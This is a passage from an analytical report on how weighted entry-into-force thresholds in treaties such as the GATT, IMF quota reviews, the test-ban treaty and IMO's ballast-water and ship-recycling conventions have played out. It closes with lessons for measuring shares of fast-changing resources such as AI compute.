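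The old data delayed reaching the threshold by a few days because China, the country they understated most, was among the ratifiers. If China had stayed out, the data would have overstated the remaining states' shares. A group without China that just reached 55 per cent in the table would have had only about 50 per cent of actual emissions in 2015, if its emissions had grown in line with those of the other countries outside China. A long delay would have increased the error. China reported emissions of 14.3 billion tonnes for 2021, according to Climate Cooperation China, so after a delay as long as Kyoto's, the table would have listed only about half of China's actual emissions.

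Governments had reasons to hurry that were unrelated to the weights. The US presidential election was on 8 November, and the Republican candidate, Donald Trump, had promised to withdraw. Once the agreement was in force, a party had to wait three years before giving notice and another year before leaving. Entry into force came so quickly that the rulebook was unfinished when the first meeting of the parties came due that November. Yeo reported that, until the second-last draft, negotiators had considered no option for entry into force before 2020.

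### The test-ban treaty: a fixed list and no entry into force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in September 1996 and is still not in force. It requires ratification by all 44 states listed in its Annex 2. That list also depends on data from a fixed date, but the data determine which states must ratify rather than how much each ratification counts.

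The Federation of American Scientists' *Annex 1 to the Treaty* describes how negotiators arrived at the 44 states. Several nuclear powers insisted that the treaty should not enter into force without all five recognised nuclear-weapon states and India, Israel and Pakistan. Other governments would not accept a list that looked arbitrary or named only those eight, so the negotiators wrote a formula that would include the eight without singling them out. A state is on the list if it belonged to the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, on 18 June 1996, formally took part in that year's session, and appeared in either of two International Atomic Energy Agency lists, one of power reactors as of April 1996 and the other of research reactors as of December 1995. The negotiators chose 18 June because the conference had decided on 17 June to admit Israel and other new members.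 The participation test excluded Yugoslavia, whose legal status was in dispute.

The reactor lists are now thirty years old. Belarus and the United Arab Emirates connected their first nuclear power plants to the grid in 2020, and Nigeria, Morocco and Jordan have started research reactors since 2000, but none of the five is in Annex 2. From the beginning, the annex also left out the Czech Republic and Lithuania, which were running power reactors in 1996 but did not belong to the conference.

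A current list would not bring the treaty into force, because the nine listed states that have not ratified all still have reactors and would be on any new list drawn up by the same formula. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* gives these states as China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. All five newcomers have ratified, so adding them would not create new obstacles. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, which reduced the number of listed ratifiers from 36 to 35.

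The treaty has been delayed because all 44 states listed in Annex 2 must ratify it. A total of 178 states have ratified, including 80 per cent of those in Annex 2, so a threshold of three quarters of the 44 would have brought the treaty into force. It would then have banned tests by states that mostly had no plans to hold any, while the United States, Russia and China remained free to test. The nuclear powers that insisted on full participation wanted to avoid being bound while their rivals were not, and no share below 100 per cent would have guaranteed that.

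## The GATT and the IMF: tables of shares that were later revised

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that set the rules for most world trade until the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it in 1995, had a table of fixed shares. Its members agreed on a new table in 1955, whereas governments never revised the fixed shares of the Kyoto Protocol or the Paris Agreement. The 1955 table had a second column of figures for use once Japan had joined. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that cannot meet their foreign payments, also uses fixed shares for some decisions, but it picks a new reference date each time.

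### Two tables for one threshold

Under Article XXVI, the GATT would enter into force thirty days after governments with 85 per cent of the external trade of the countries listed in Annex H had deposited instruments of acceptance. The annex gave each government's percentage.

The 1947 annex, available in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, has twenty entries. Each percentage is based on the average of a country's trade in 1938 and in the latest twelve months for which figures were available. Since 1938 was the last full year before the war in Europe and the later period fell during the recovery, the average presumably kept either from deciding the weights alone. A table of weighted votes from the same negotiations, also in Papers Past, uses the same average and cites United Nations bulletins of April and June 1947 for trade figures. The negotiators fixed the shares by printing them in the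 annex, so newer trade figures would not change them automatically. India and Pakistan, newly separate states, had a joint share of 3.3 per cent, which they were to divide by agreement.

By 1955, fourteen members, including West Germany and Italy, had no entry in the table, while China and the customs union of Lebanon and Syria had entries but were no longer members. According to the WTO's *Article XXVI Acceptance, Entry into Force and Registration*, governments revised the annex that year to reflect the new membership and update the trade figures. They based the new shares on average trade from 1949 to 1953 and calculated them twice, without Japan (Column I) and with it (Column II).

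| Share of listed trade, % | 1947 table | 1955 table, Column I | 1955 table, Column II |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 25.7 | 20.3 | 19.8 |
| United States | 25.2 | 20.6 | 20.1 |
| Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands | 10.9 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| France | 9.4 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| Canada | 7.2 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| West Germany | not listed | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| India and Pakistan | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Australia | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
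| Italy | not listed | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| China | 2.7 | not listed | not listed |
| Japan | not listed | not listed | 2.3 |
| Others | 12.4 | 20.1 | 19.8 |

The British and American shares fell by about five points each, mostly because of the new members. Counting only the countries in both tables, each had about 26 per cent of trade on the old base and about 25 per cent on the new one. Both kept a veto because each still had more than 15 per cent.

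Adding members changed which countries could meet the threshold. The countries from the 1947 table that were still members held only 82.6 per cent in Column I (83.9 per cent with Indonesia, which had been Dutch territory in 1947), so they could no longer bring the GATT into force without at least one newcomer. Under the old table they could have done so, because newcomers had no weight.

The new annex had two columns because the drafters expected Japan to join but did not know when. Japan had applied in 1952, but several members were reluctant, which ruled out tariff negotiations before 1954, according to a memorandum in the papers of the German Bundestag. Under a note in the annex, Column I would apply if governments reached 85 per cent under it before Japan joined. Otherwise, Column II would apply from Japan's accession.

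The choice could have decided whether the threshold was met. If every member except France and West Germany had accepted, the accepting members would have had a combined share of 86.0 per cent in Column I, enough for entry into force, but 84.0 per cent in Column II, because its total included Japan's trade. A group without Japan needed 87 per cent of Column I to have 85 per cent of Column II. Governments close to the threshold would therefore have had a reason to deposit their acceptances before Japan joined. Under the note, a threshold met by then stayed met even if Japan joined during the thirty days before entry into force.

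Column I never applied, because Japan joined in 1955 and the protocol of amendments containing the new annex did not enter into force until 7 October 1957. Until then, the 1947 table remained legally effective, although it included neither Japan nor West Germany. A replacement table that has to be ratified can be out of date by the time it takes effect, and governments may have to use the old one in the meantime.

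### Provisional application and the unmet threshold

Only two governments ever accepted the GATT definitively. Liberia accepted it in May 1950 and withdrew in June 1953, and Haiti accepted it in March 1952. Neither was in the 1947 table, so the running total was zero until 1957, when the new table gave Haiti 0.1 per cent, the highest the total ever reached.

Governments had little reason to raise it, because the GATT was already operating under a Protocol of Provisional Application, drawn up on 30 October 1947, the same day as the agreement (text in the WTO's *Provisional Application of the General Agreement*). Eight governments (Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States) agreed to apply the GATT from 1 January 1948, provided that all eight signed the protocol by 15 November 1947. Others could join by signing later.

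Provisional application also had an entry-into-force rule, but the rule listed countries by name instead of setting a percentage. The eight listed countries held 81.6 per cent of trade in the 1947 annex, 3.4 points less than Article XXVI required. However, the annex included the trade of colonies, and four of the eight at first committed only their home territories. Provisional application therefore brought together, within ten weeks, nearly the same group as the weighted threshold was meant to.

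Provisional application also required less of governments. They had to apply the tariff cuts in full, but Part II, which covers matters such as internal taxes, subsidies and import quotas, only as far as their existing laws allowed. They could withdraw on sixty days' notice. Several delegations had warned that definitive entry into force might take a long time, and the drafters wanted the tariff cuts to start early. The drafters also expected a larger treaty, the Havana Charter for an International Trade Organization, which never entered into force, to replace Part II soon, so it made little sense to ask parliaments to change their laws twice.

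The exemption for existing laws made definitive acceptance unattractive. In 1949, for example, a GATT working party examined a Brazilian law of 1945 that taxed imported goods more heavily than domestic ones. It found that the tax broke the GATT's rules but that Brazil could keep it while applying the agreement provisionally, because only the Brazilian Congress could change the law. Brazil would have lost that protection by accepting the GATT definitively, and would have gained almost nothing.

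In 1955 the members tried to remove this obstacle. They agreed unanimously that a government could accept the GATT definitively and still keep its exemption if it submitted a list of the laws concerned. The members would review progress on those laws every year and the whole situation after three years. No major trading country took up the offer, so the prospect of losing the exemption was not the only thing deterring governments. Definitive acceptance still meant listing old laws for annual review, and it brought no additional trade benefits.

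Members discussed definitive application again in 1965, 1977 and 1990 without result. When the WTO took over in 1995, its founding agreement bound all members definitively to an updated GATT. The provisional arrangements lapsed a year later, after the 1947 agreement had operated for 48 years without entering into force.

Annex H would have been a poor measure of trade shares by then. Of the 128 members at the start of 1995, about 90 had no entry in the table. Sixty-three had joined through a simplified procedure for territories that gained control of their own trade policy. Most of these had been colonies in 1955, so the table counted their trade in the share of the country that governed them. Japan's share was still listed as 2.3 per cent. The table didn't need correcting because it was not in use.

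As with the cocoa agreements, provisional application can let states put a treaty into practice even when its entry-into-force threshold is unlikely to be met. But it removes the pressure to ratify that the threshold was meant to create, because states can get most of the benefits without ratifying. The GATT's members accepted this tradeoff and got a working system of tariff cuts, with weaker obligations on everything else.

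### The IMF's two rules

Each member of the IMF has a quota, the amount it subscribes to the Fund. The quota sets most of the member's votes and affects how much it can borrow. The IMF measures quotas in special drawing rights (SDR), its own unit of account. Members use different procedures to change the Fund's rules and its finances, and only one of those procedures fixes the shares.

Most amendments to the IMF's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, enter into force for all members once three fifths of the members, with 85 per cent of the total voting power, have accepted them. This is an updated share because it uses the votes as they stand when the acceptances are counted. For a general increase in quotas, the Board of Governors, on which every member has a seat, must first approve the increase with 85 per cent of the votes. Each member must then consent to its own increase, and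 the Board's resolution normally provides that no increase takes effect until members that held a set percentage of quotas on a named past date have consented.

The Fourteenth General Review, which the governors approved in December 2010, combined the two rules. Its quota increases required consent from members with 70 per cent of quotas on 5 November 2010, when the IMF's Executive Board agreed on the package. The increases also depended on the entry into force of two amendments to the Articles, one from 2008 and one from 2010. The amendments needed 85 per cent of current votes, so the effective threshold was 85 per cent, as the IMF's *Sixteenth General Review of Quotas* (2023) notes.

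That difference gave the United States a veto over the 2010 amendment. It held about 17 per cent of both quotas and votes, too little to stop the other members from reaching 70 per cent of quotas, which they did without it. Congress approved the package only in December 2015. In the middle of that month, 21 members had still not consented to their quota increases, according to the IMF. The amendment and the quota increases took effect in January 2016, more than five years after the reference date.

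The 2008 amendment entered into force in March 2011. It increased the basic votes that every member has regardless of its quota, and 54 members became eligible for larger quotas at the same time. The 2010 amendment therefore depended on the new distribution of votes, while consents to the quota increases were still weighted by the quotas of November 2010.

### The Sixteenth Review, still waiting in late 2026

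The current increase uses one threshold, 85 per cent of quotas on 7 November 2023, again the day the Executive Board adopted the proposal. The Fund set the same percentage in its Eleventh Review in 1998. The governors approved the current increase on 15 December 2023 with 92.86 per cent of the votes. It would raise every quota by half, bringing the total to SDR 715.7 billion (about $960 billion), and leave every member's share unchanged.

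Consent has been much slower than the vote, partly because many governments need their legislatures to approve the payment. According to the IMF, 42 members with 36.65 per cent of quotas had consented by 31 October 2024. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) reports 132 members with 72.78 per cent on 29 October 2025, 12.22 points short of the 85 per cent required. The United States, with about 17.4 per cent, had not consented, and the other members together hold only about 82.6 per cent. The American governor must have voted for the increase in 2023, since the resolution could not have reached 85 per cent otherwise, but that vote did not commit Congress.

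A second condition concerns the New Arrangements to Borrow, a set of credit lines from 40 members and central banks that the quota increase would partly replace. Normally, every participant whose credit line changes must agree. To keep one or two lenders from blocking the reduction, the Fund provided that once participants with 90 per cent of the credit had consented, the reduction could go ahead without the others after a deadline. In October 2025, participants with 83.90 per cent had consented and two had not.

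The original deadline for quota consents was 15 November 2024. The Executive Board has extended it six months at a time, most recently to 15 November 2026, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). The increase had still not taken effect by mid-October 2026. The Chinese outlet TMTPost reports that the IMF's ministerial committee, meeting in Bangkok on 16 and 17 October, called on members to finish their domestic approvals quickly. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said days earlier that the Fund had sufficient resources, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

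Fixing the shares at 7 November 2023 has made little difference to the count. Liechtenstein, which joined the IMF in October 2024, appears among the members yet to consent but has no weight because it had no quota on that date. Afghanistan, Myanmar and Venezuela cannot currently consent, yet their quotas, about 1 per cent of the total, remain in the denominator. Recalculating the shares today would give almost the same figures, since quotas change only when the Fund and the member agree to change them. Nobody has to estimate the shares, because the IMF keeps the accounts from which they come.

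Weights can be outdated even when the reference date is recent. On the 2023 figures, China has 6.40 per cent of quotas and Japan 6.47 per cent, although China's economy is several times larger. The last realignment was agreed in 2010. Because members disagreed about a new formula, the Sixteenth Review left shares unchanged and deferred the question to the Seventeenth, with proposals due by June 2025. In October 2026 the governor of China's central bank, Pan Gongsheng, was still calling for agreement on a formula and a timetable.

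### Planned replacement and a new date for each decision

The GATT's two columns are a fixed table and its planned replacement. Both sets of shares were in print from the start, and the switch needed no vote or new data. This method works for changes that drafters can measure in advance. The GATT's drafters already knew Japan's trade for 1949 to 1953 and lacked only the date when Japan would join. They could not have printed a column for trade in 1970. To plan for growth in trade, they would have had to agree on a formula and a source of data.

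The IMF fixes the shares for each decision and updates them for the next. The Executive Board can extend the deadline but cannot move the reference date or lower the threshold without going back to the governors. When a decision is delayed, as the Fourteenth Review was, its shares become outdated like those in any other fixed table.

This method also works only if an institution already exists and makes the same kind of decision repeatedly. A new treaty enters into force only once, before it has a governing body, so its negotiators must set the first reference date themselves. They could still provide for a new date for each later amendment, which would matter most for a fast-growing resource such as AI compute.

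## The Ballast Water Management Convention: shares recalculated as the world fleet changed

The Ballast Water Management Convention has no reference date, whereas governments replaced the GATT's table of shares once and the IMF chooses a new reference date for each quota increase. The convention's entry into force depended on the ratifying states' share of the world's merchant fleet, which rose and fell as owners built, scrapped and re-registered ships. Governments adopted the convention in London on 13 February 2004, and it entered into force on 8 September 2017. For almost five years in between, tonnage was the only unmet condition, and for the last nine months before it was met, the ratifying states were short by less than one per cent of the world fleet.

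### The rule and what it measures

Ships take on ballast water to stay stable and discharge it at other ports, along with the organisms in it. According to IMO (2016), zebra mussels travelled this way from the Black Sea to western Europe and North America, where they block water intake pipes. The convention requires ships in international trade to manage their ballast water, and most of them need an on-board treatment system to comply.

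IMO's *Contribution of the International Maritime Organization to the UN Secretary-General's Report* (2015) states that the convention enters into force twelve months after ratification by at least 30 states with combined merchant fleets of at least 35 per cent of the world's gross tonnage. (IMO's Hong Kong Convention on ship recycling adds a third condition, tied to recycling capacity.) Article 1, printed in the UK government's *International Convention for the Control and Management of Ships' Ballast Water* (2021), defines gross tonnage by the rules of an earlier treaty on measuring ships, so every state measures a ship in the same way. The convention has no such rule for whole fleets. It includes no table of shares, names no data source and sets no date for measuring the fleets.

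The first condition, that 30 states join, was the easier one to meet. Mongolia and Palau brought the number to 30 on 28 September 2011, according to the deposit dates in the Dutch Treaty Database (Verdragenbank, *International Convention for the control and management of ships' ballast water*). Landlocked Mongolia counted as one state, as did Japan when it joined three years later.

For the tonnage condition, a state's fleet means the ships on its register, whoever owns them. Owners can register ships abroad and later move them to other registers, so a state's share can change without anyone building or scrapping a ship. A transfer does not change the world total, but a new ship adds to it. In June 2016, the parties held 34.87 per cent of world tonnage. To reach 35 per cent, they would have needed transfers from other registers equal to 0.13 per cent of world tonnage, or new ships equal to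 0.20 per cent. They would also have reached it if owners had scrapped ships on other registers equal to 0.37 per cent and nothing else had changed.

A state can also have more than one ship register. China joined in October 2018 without Hong Kong, which has its own large register. When China extended the convention to Hong Kong in 2020, the parties' share rose from 81.83 to 90.98 per cent (IMO 2020), although no new state had joined. The increase was about a quarter of the original threshold, so a treaty weighted by fleets needs a rule on territories.

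### Where the tonnage figures come from

IMO relied on a commercial supplier, IHS Maritime & Trade, for fleet figures. According to IMO (2015), the company normally delivered two sets a year. IMO used the 31 December figures for treaty purposes and the 30 June figures to calculate members' dues, which depend partly on tonnage. Governments reported their fleets to the company and had until 31 October to confirm the numbers. IMO's deadline for setting the dues was so tight that some June figures reached it unverified.

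An error in one state's fleet figure changes its dues only a little, but when a treaty is close to its threshold, the same error can decide whether every ship in international trade has to comply. Because dues rise with fleet size, governments have a reason not to exaggerate their fleets, although this does nothing to prevent careless or outdated reporting.

Between one December set of fleet data and the next, IMO seems to have added each new state's share to the last published total. When Peru joined with 0.06 per cent of the world fleet, the total rose from 34.81 to 34.87 per cent. The denominator was therefore not always up to date, and the total could jump when new data arrived even if no state had joined.

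### The running total from 2014 to 2017

The table matches Verdragenbank's deposit dates with the totals that IMO and others published at the time.

| Date of total | States | Share of world tonnage, % | Joined since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2014 | 38 | 30.38 | |
| Mid-2014 | 40 | 30.25 | Tonga, Republic of the Congo |
| 10 October 2014 | 42 | 32.02 | Jordan, Japan |
| Later in October 2014 | 43 | 32.54 | Turkey |
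| Mid-2015 | 44 | 32.86 | Georgia |
| October 2015 | 44 | 32.89 | none |
| 31 December 2015 | 47 | 34.35 | Morocco, Indonesia, Ghana |
| Late May 2016 | 50 | 34.81 | Belgium, Fiji, Saint Lucia |
| 10 June 2016 | 51 | 34.87 | Peru |
| 8 September 2016 | 52 | 35.14 | Finland |
| Early 2017 | 54 | 53.30 | Panama, New Zealand |

The share fell in the first half of 2014 even though two states joined. Baughen's *International Maritime Law* gave 30.38 per cent for 38 states, and IMO's *Contribution of the International Maritime Organization to the UN Secretary-General's Report* (2014) gave 30.25 per cent for 40. The combined fleet of the first 38 states must have shrunk by at least 0.6 per cent relative to the rest of the world's. The most likely cause is the arrival of the December 2013 data.

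A year later, the total rose while the 44 parties stayed the same. It was 32.86 per cent in IMO's report to the United Nations in mid-2015 and 32.89 per cent in a speech that IMO reported in October.

Shifts of 0.13 and 0.03 points were trivial while the total was still more than two points short of the threshold. States with large registers mattered far more. Japan and Jordan together raised the total by almost 1.8 points. A status table published by Chile's maritime authority, Directemar (2018), shows the total at 53.30 per cent once Panama and New Zealand had joined, 18 points above the level when Finland deposited its instrument. Panama accounted for nearly all of that increase. If Panama had ratified in 2014, the convention would have passed the threshold at once, and the small shifts would not have mattered.

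### The count of November 2015

Morocco deposited its instrument on 23 November 2015, Indonesia on 24 November and Ghana on 26 November, bringing the number of contracting states to 47. In October, the contracting states' combined share of world tonnage had been 2.11 percentage points short of the required 35 per cent, and whether the three new fleets closed the gap depended mostly on Indonesia's fleet. A headline in the Lloyd's List article *IMO could push through ballast water convention* described the tonnage as teetering at 35 per cent.

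On 16 December IMO sent its members that year's June tonnage figures for calculating dues. On those figures, the threshold might have been met, but only by a very small margin, which industry sources put at 0.02 to 0.03 percentage points (Seatrade Maritime News, 2015). Some of the figures were unverified, and IMO knew that some parties had gained tonnage since June while others had lost it. Koji Sekimizu, IMO's Secretary-General and so the depositary, therefore asked for a complete verification of tonnage at the time of the three deposits. If the fleets had been large enough, the convention would have entered into force on 24 November 2016, twelve months after Indonesia's deposit, and Ghana's would not have been needed.

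Valuing fleets at the date of deposit follows from the wording of the trigger, which counts from the date on which the states have ratified. It requires data that nobody routinely collects, since the regular data sets describe fleets in June and December.

In January 2016 IMO's *Insufficient tonnage to trigger entry into force despite recent ratifications* put the 47 fleets at 34.56 per cent of world tonnage "at most", with checks still running. Because this upper limit was below the required 35 per cent, IMO could rule out entry into force before the checks were finished. Navigator Magazine's *Verification of tonnage figures for BWM Convention completed* (2016) reported the final figure, 34.35 per cent, on 15 February, twelve weeks after Indonesia's deposit.

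That last figure was for 31 December 2015, IMO's usual date for treaties, not the November days Sekimizu specified. The total was 0.65 points short, so five weeks of ship movements made no difference. If the verified total had been 35.02 per cent, governments could reasonably have asked which day counted, since the convention did not specify one.

The first estimate was about 0.7 percentage points too high, or 2 per cent of the ratifying states' tonnage. Part of the difference may have been a real change in tonnage between June and December. But *The continuing debacle over ratifying the ballast water convention* (Seatrade Maritime News, 2016) blamed doubt about the size of the Indonesian fleet and called it hard to believe that the discrepancy had not been obvious. An error of 2 per cent is small compared with the uncertainty in estimates of AI compute. Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI's holdings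 extends about a quarter above and below its central estimate. Ships are large, have registration papers and are charged fees by size, yet the depositary needed nearly three months to settle the figure.

IMO kept the uncorrected June figures for calculating dues because its procedures did not allow a correction. The same fleets therefore had two official sizes, one for billing members and one for deciding whether the treaty could enter into force. Sekimizu refused to announce entry into force based on the billing figures, which avoided a retraction like the one the United Nations had to make over the statelessness protocol in 1973.

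### Finland and the last tenth of a point

Belgium, Fiji and Saint Lucia joined in the spring of 2016, and Peru followed on 10 June. Seatrade Maritime News reported that the total was then still 0.13 percentage points short of the threshold. Finland deposited its instrument on 8 September, and the same day IMO announced that the 52 parties had 35.1441 per cent of world merchant tonnage, enough to bring the convention into force a year later.

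Splash247's *Finland signs Ballast Water Management Convention, will enter into force in 2017* (2016) put Finland's fleet at 0.14 per cent of world tonnage. Adding that to 34.87 per cent gives 35.01 per cent, not 35.14. Either Finland's share was about twice as large in IMO's data, or IMO had recalculated the other 51 fleets' shares since June.

If IMO had recalculated the shares, the 51 earlier parties' total just before Finland joined was between 34.999 and 35.009 per cent. They may therefore already have passed the 35 per cent threshold because ships had joined their registers. The twelve-month period before entry into force could then have begun, unnoticed, on some day between June and September.

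IMO treated Finland's deposit as the trigger, which was practical because a depositary can check the total when an instrument arrives but cannot track the world fleet every day. The wording, however, does not clearly require this. A clause that counts from the date on which states with 35 per cent "have ratified" could also be met when the combined share of earlier ratifiers later reaches 35 per cent. Drafters who use updated shares should specify in the text which reading applies. Testing only at deposits makes the date certain, but it can leave a treaty waiting for one more ratification, however small, after the ratifiers' share has passed the threshold.

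The margin of 0.1441 points could easily have disappeared. If the parties' fleets had fallen 0.6 per cent behind the rest of the world's over the following year, as they did in early 2014, the total would have dropped back to 35.00 per cent. On the natural reading of the clause, this would not have mattered, because a twelve-month period starts once the condition is met and the share does not have to be measured again at the end. The question never arose, since Panama joined on 19 October, six weeks after Finland, and raised the total too far above 35 per cent for such changes to matter.

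### Shipowners without a date

The convention originally set compliance dates, which passed before states with enough tonnage had ratified it. In December 2013 IMO's Assembly recommended replacing them. According to Baughen, ships built before entry into force would not have to meet the treatment standard until their first renewal survey after entry into force. A renewal survey is the thorough inspection a ship needs to renew its certificates, normally every five years. The deadline for existing ships thus came to depend on the tonnage count.

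The nine and a half months between 24 November 2016 and 8 September 2017 could therefore give a particular owner a much longer delay. If Indonesia's deposit had met the threshold, a ship with a renewal survey in January 2017 would have needed a treatment system at that survey under the 2013 recommendation. With the later date, it could have waited until its next renewal survey, about five years later.

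Forecasts of when the convention's entry-into-force conditions would be met were unreliable. In October 2014, after Japan and Turkey had joined, the ship insurer Skuld told its members in *Ballast Water Management Convention update* (2014) that this might happen within months, but it took almost two years. Owners who relied on such forecasts could spend millions on equipment early and then find that the approval standards had changed. In May 2015, IMO agreed a "roadmap" under which ships that had installed approved systems early should not be penalised. The United States was meanwhile pursuing its own rules.

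The verification of 2015–16 could also have shortened shipowners' time to prepare, because the twelve-month waiting period would have run from the deposit, not the announcement. Seatrade's commentary estimated that owners would have had ten months. By the time the final figure came out in mid-February, only about nine months would have been left. A drafter could avoid this by starting the waiting period when the depositary confirms the total, but a slow count would then delay the treaty.

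Manufacturers of treatment systems had increased production and marketing, but the same commentary observed that customers were highly reluctant to buy. Owners had won relief for existing ships, but Sekimizu complained in May 2015 that it could not take effect until the convention did, according to Seatrade Maritime News.

Governments also misjudged when the convention would enter into force. Between 2008 and 2011, France, Sweden, the Netherlands, Croatia and Iran attached declarations to their instruments giving certain ships built in 2009 until the end of 2011 at the latest to comply. All five declarations expired almost six years before the convention entered into force. Denmark was more careful in 2012 and made a reservation that would lapse if the convention entered into force after 30 June 2015, which it did.

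### Whether anyone chose their moment

IMO's statements and the trade press from these years do not mention any government timing its deposit to reach or miss 35 per cent. There is clearer evidence that the International Chamber of Shipping (ICS), the shipowners' main international association, tried to hold ratifications back. It spent two years discouraging governments from joining because it wanted IMO to approve treatment systems more strictly, so that owners would not buy approved equipment and then fail inspections in port. It dropped its opposition in December 2014, after IMO had agreed to revise its guidelines, when the total was 2.46 percentage points short of 35 per cent. Seatrade Maritime News' *IMO praises ICS reversal of two-year BWM opposition* quotes Sekimizu as saying that the ICS position had had "considerable influence over the decisions of IMO Member States".

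Sekimizu had an interest in saying so, since he was urging governments to change course, and the deposit dates support him only weakly. Nine states joined in the two years before the campaign, seven during it, including Germany and Japan, and ten in the two years after. In the eleven months after the ICS changed its position, only Georgia joined. The campaign may still have kept a few large registers away, which is enough to delay entry into force under a weighted trigger. But the dispute was over equipment and had nothing to do with how the shares were calculated, so the same campaign would have worked against a treaty with fixed shares.

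Finland's timing is harder to interpret. In late 2015, ten months before Finland ratified, Lloyd's List described it as about to do so. If it had ratified that December, Peru's accession in June 2016 would have brought the total to 35.01 per cent on the published figures, and the convention would have entered into force three months earlier. Nothing suggests that Finland waited on purpose. Its government could hardly have known that its 0.14 per cent share of the world fleet would be decisive, because in December even IMO did not know whether the threshold had already been met.

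Panama had begun its ratification by January 2016, and on the day before Finland's deposit an ICS official expected Panama to ratify within a month or two. So by September the industry could expect the convention to enter into force even without Finland, whose deposit brought the date forward by 41 days.

States joined faster once the entry-into-force date was certain. Seven deposited instruments in the year before Finland did, and twelve in the year after, including Greece, Singapore and the Bahamas, all with large ship registers. Malta, which also had a large register, deposited its instrument on 7 September 2017, the day before the convention entered into force.

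## The Hong Kong Convention: a requirement that grows as states join

IMO's Hong Kong Convention, which regulates the scrapping of old ships, has a tonnage threshold like that of the Ballast Water Management Convention, and each state's share also changes with the world fleet. The ratifying states must also have enough scrapping capacity for their own ships. When a state with many ships and no scrapping yards joins, the treaty gets closer to the tonnage threshold but further from the recycling threshold. Governments adopted the convention on 15 May 2009 and met its conditions only on 26 June 2023, when Bangladesh and Liberia joined on the same day.

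### The three conditions

Article 17 of the *2009 Hong Kong International Convention for the Safe and Environmentally Sound Recycling*, as published by the NUS Centre for International Law, brings the convention into force 24 months after states meet three conditions. At least 15 states must join, their merchant fleets must make up at least 40 per cent of world gross tonnage, and their "combined maximum annual ship recycling volume" during the preceding ten years must be at least 3 per cent of their fleets' combined gross tonnage.

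The third condition reflects how concentrated the industry is. According to IMO's *Recycling of ships and the Hong Kong Convention*, Bangladesh, China, India, Pakistan and Turkey do almost all the world's ship recycling. Without the condition, states with large registers could have brought the convention into force while every major yard stayed outside it. Yards that scrap 3 per cent of a fleet each year would take about 33 years to scrap all of it, which is roughly a ship's working life.

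The phrase "combined maximum annual" can be read two ways. The depositary could add up all the states' volumes for each year and take the highest year, or take each state's own highest year and add those. IMO's environment committee chose the second method two months after adoption, in *Calculation of Recycling Capacity for Meeting the Entry-into-Force Conditions* (2009). The committee also named the data source, a table in the annual *World Casualty Statistics*. The drafters of the ballast water treaty had not named one. The publisher has since changed hands and stopped printing the volume, but IMO could use the successor's data without an amendment because the source is named in a committee resolution, not in the treaty.

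### Why joining raises the bar

The recycling test is again a division, but the denominator is the ratifying states' own fleet instead of the world's:

ratifying states' recycling volume ÷ ratifying states' fleet ≥ 3%

Every 100 gross tons (GT) of shipping that a new member brings adds 3 GT to the required recycling volume. Liberia had 246.5 million GT in mid-2023, according to Ships & Ports (2023), so its accession raised the requirement by 7.4 million GT. By comparison, Pakistan, one of the five largest ship-recycling countries, scrapped at most 5.5 million GT in any year from 2006 to 2015.

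The requirement also grows when existing members register more ships. IMO's secretariat published the minimum recycling volume that would be needed if the ratifying states had exactly 40 per cent of the world fleet. On the 2013 fleet, it was 13.5 million GT. IMO's *Calculation of recycling capacity for meeting the entry into force conditions* (2014) noted that India and Turkey together would meet this minimum. They had 13.75 million GT between them. One year later the minimum was 14.0 million GT, and the two countries no longer met it. By the end of 2020 it was 17.2 million GT.

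India and Turkey both joined in 2019, India on 28 November as the fifteenth state. Maritime Professional's *India Accedes to Ship Recycling Convention* (2019) reported that the convention still needed more tonnage and more recycling volume. By September 2021, 17 states with 29.77 per cent of world tonnage had ratified. IMO's *Calculation of recycling capacity for meeting the entry-into-force conditions* (2021) gives them a fleet of 426.9 million GT and a recycling volume of 13.95 million GT, or 3.27 per cent of that fleet. This met the third condition, but only because their fleet was still below the 40 per cent of world tonnage that the second condition requires. If the same states had owned 40 per cent of the world fleet, their yards would have been more than 3 million GT short of the required recycling volume.

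The percentage then fell for two reasons. Luxembourg, São Tomé and Príncipe, and Portugal joined in 2022 and 2023, adding ships but hardly any recycling yards, and the earlier members' fleets grew along with the world's. On the fleet figures for June 2023, the 20 states had about 474 million GT. If their recycling volume was still 13.95 million GT, the percentage had fallen to 2.9. Most of the drop came from growth in the earlier members' fleets, since the three new members raised the ratifying states' share of world tonnage by less than half a percentage point.

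### Bangladesh and Liberia

After Portugal's accession in March 2023, IMO put the 20 contracting states at 30.16 per cent of world tonnage, almost ten points short of the required 40 per cent. Three months later, IMO (2023) announced that Bangladesh and Liberia had brought the total to 22 states with 45.81 per cent of world tonnage, and the recycling volume to 23,848,453 GT, or 3.31 per cent. This last figure is a percentage of the states' combined fleet, although the announcement describes it as a percentage "of the required recycling volume". The 22 states exceeded the required volume of 21.6 million GT by about a tenth.

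IMO did not publish the combined fleet, but the figures imply it: 23.85 million is 3.31 per cent of about 720 million GT. The table uses this total to show what each accession would have done alone, and what would have happened if the Marshall Islands had joined as well. (It assumes that the 20 earlier members' recycling volume had not changed since 2021. Bangladesh's fleet is too small to affect the rounded figures.)

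| Ratifying states | Share of world tonnage, % | Fleet, million GT | Recycling volume required | Recycling volume counted | Volume as % of fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 states before 26 June 2023 | 30 | 474 | 14.2 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| With Bangladesh only | 30 | 474 | 14.2 | 23.8 | 5.0 |
| With Liberia only | 46 | 720 | 21.6 | 14.0 | 1.9 |
| With both | 46 | 720 | 21.6 | 23.8 | 3.3 |
| With both and the Marshall Islands | 58 | 907 | 27.2 | 23.8 | 2.6 |

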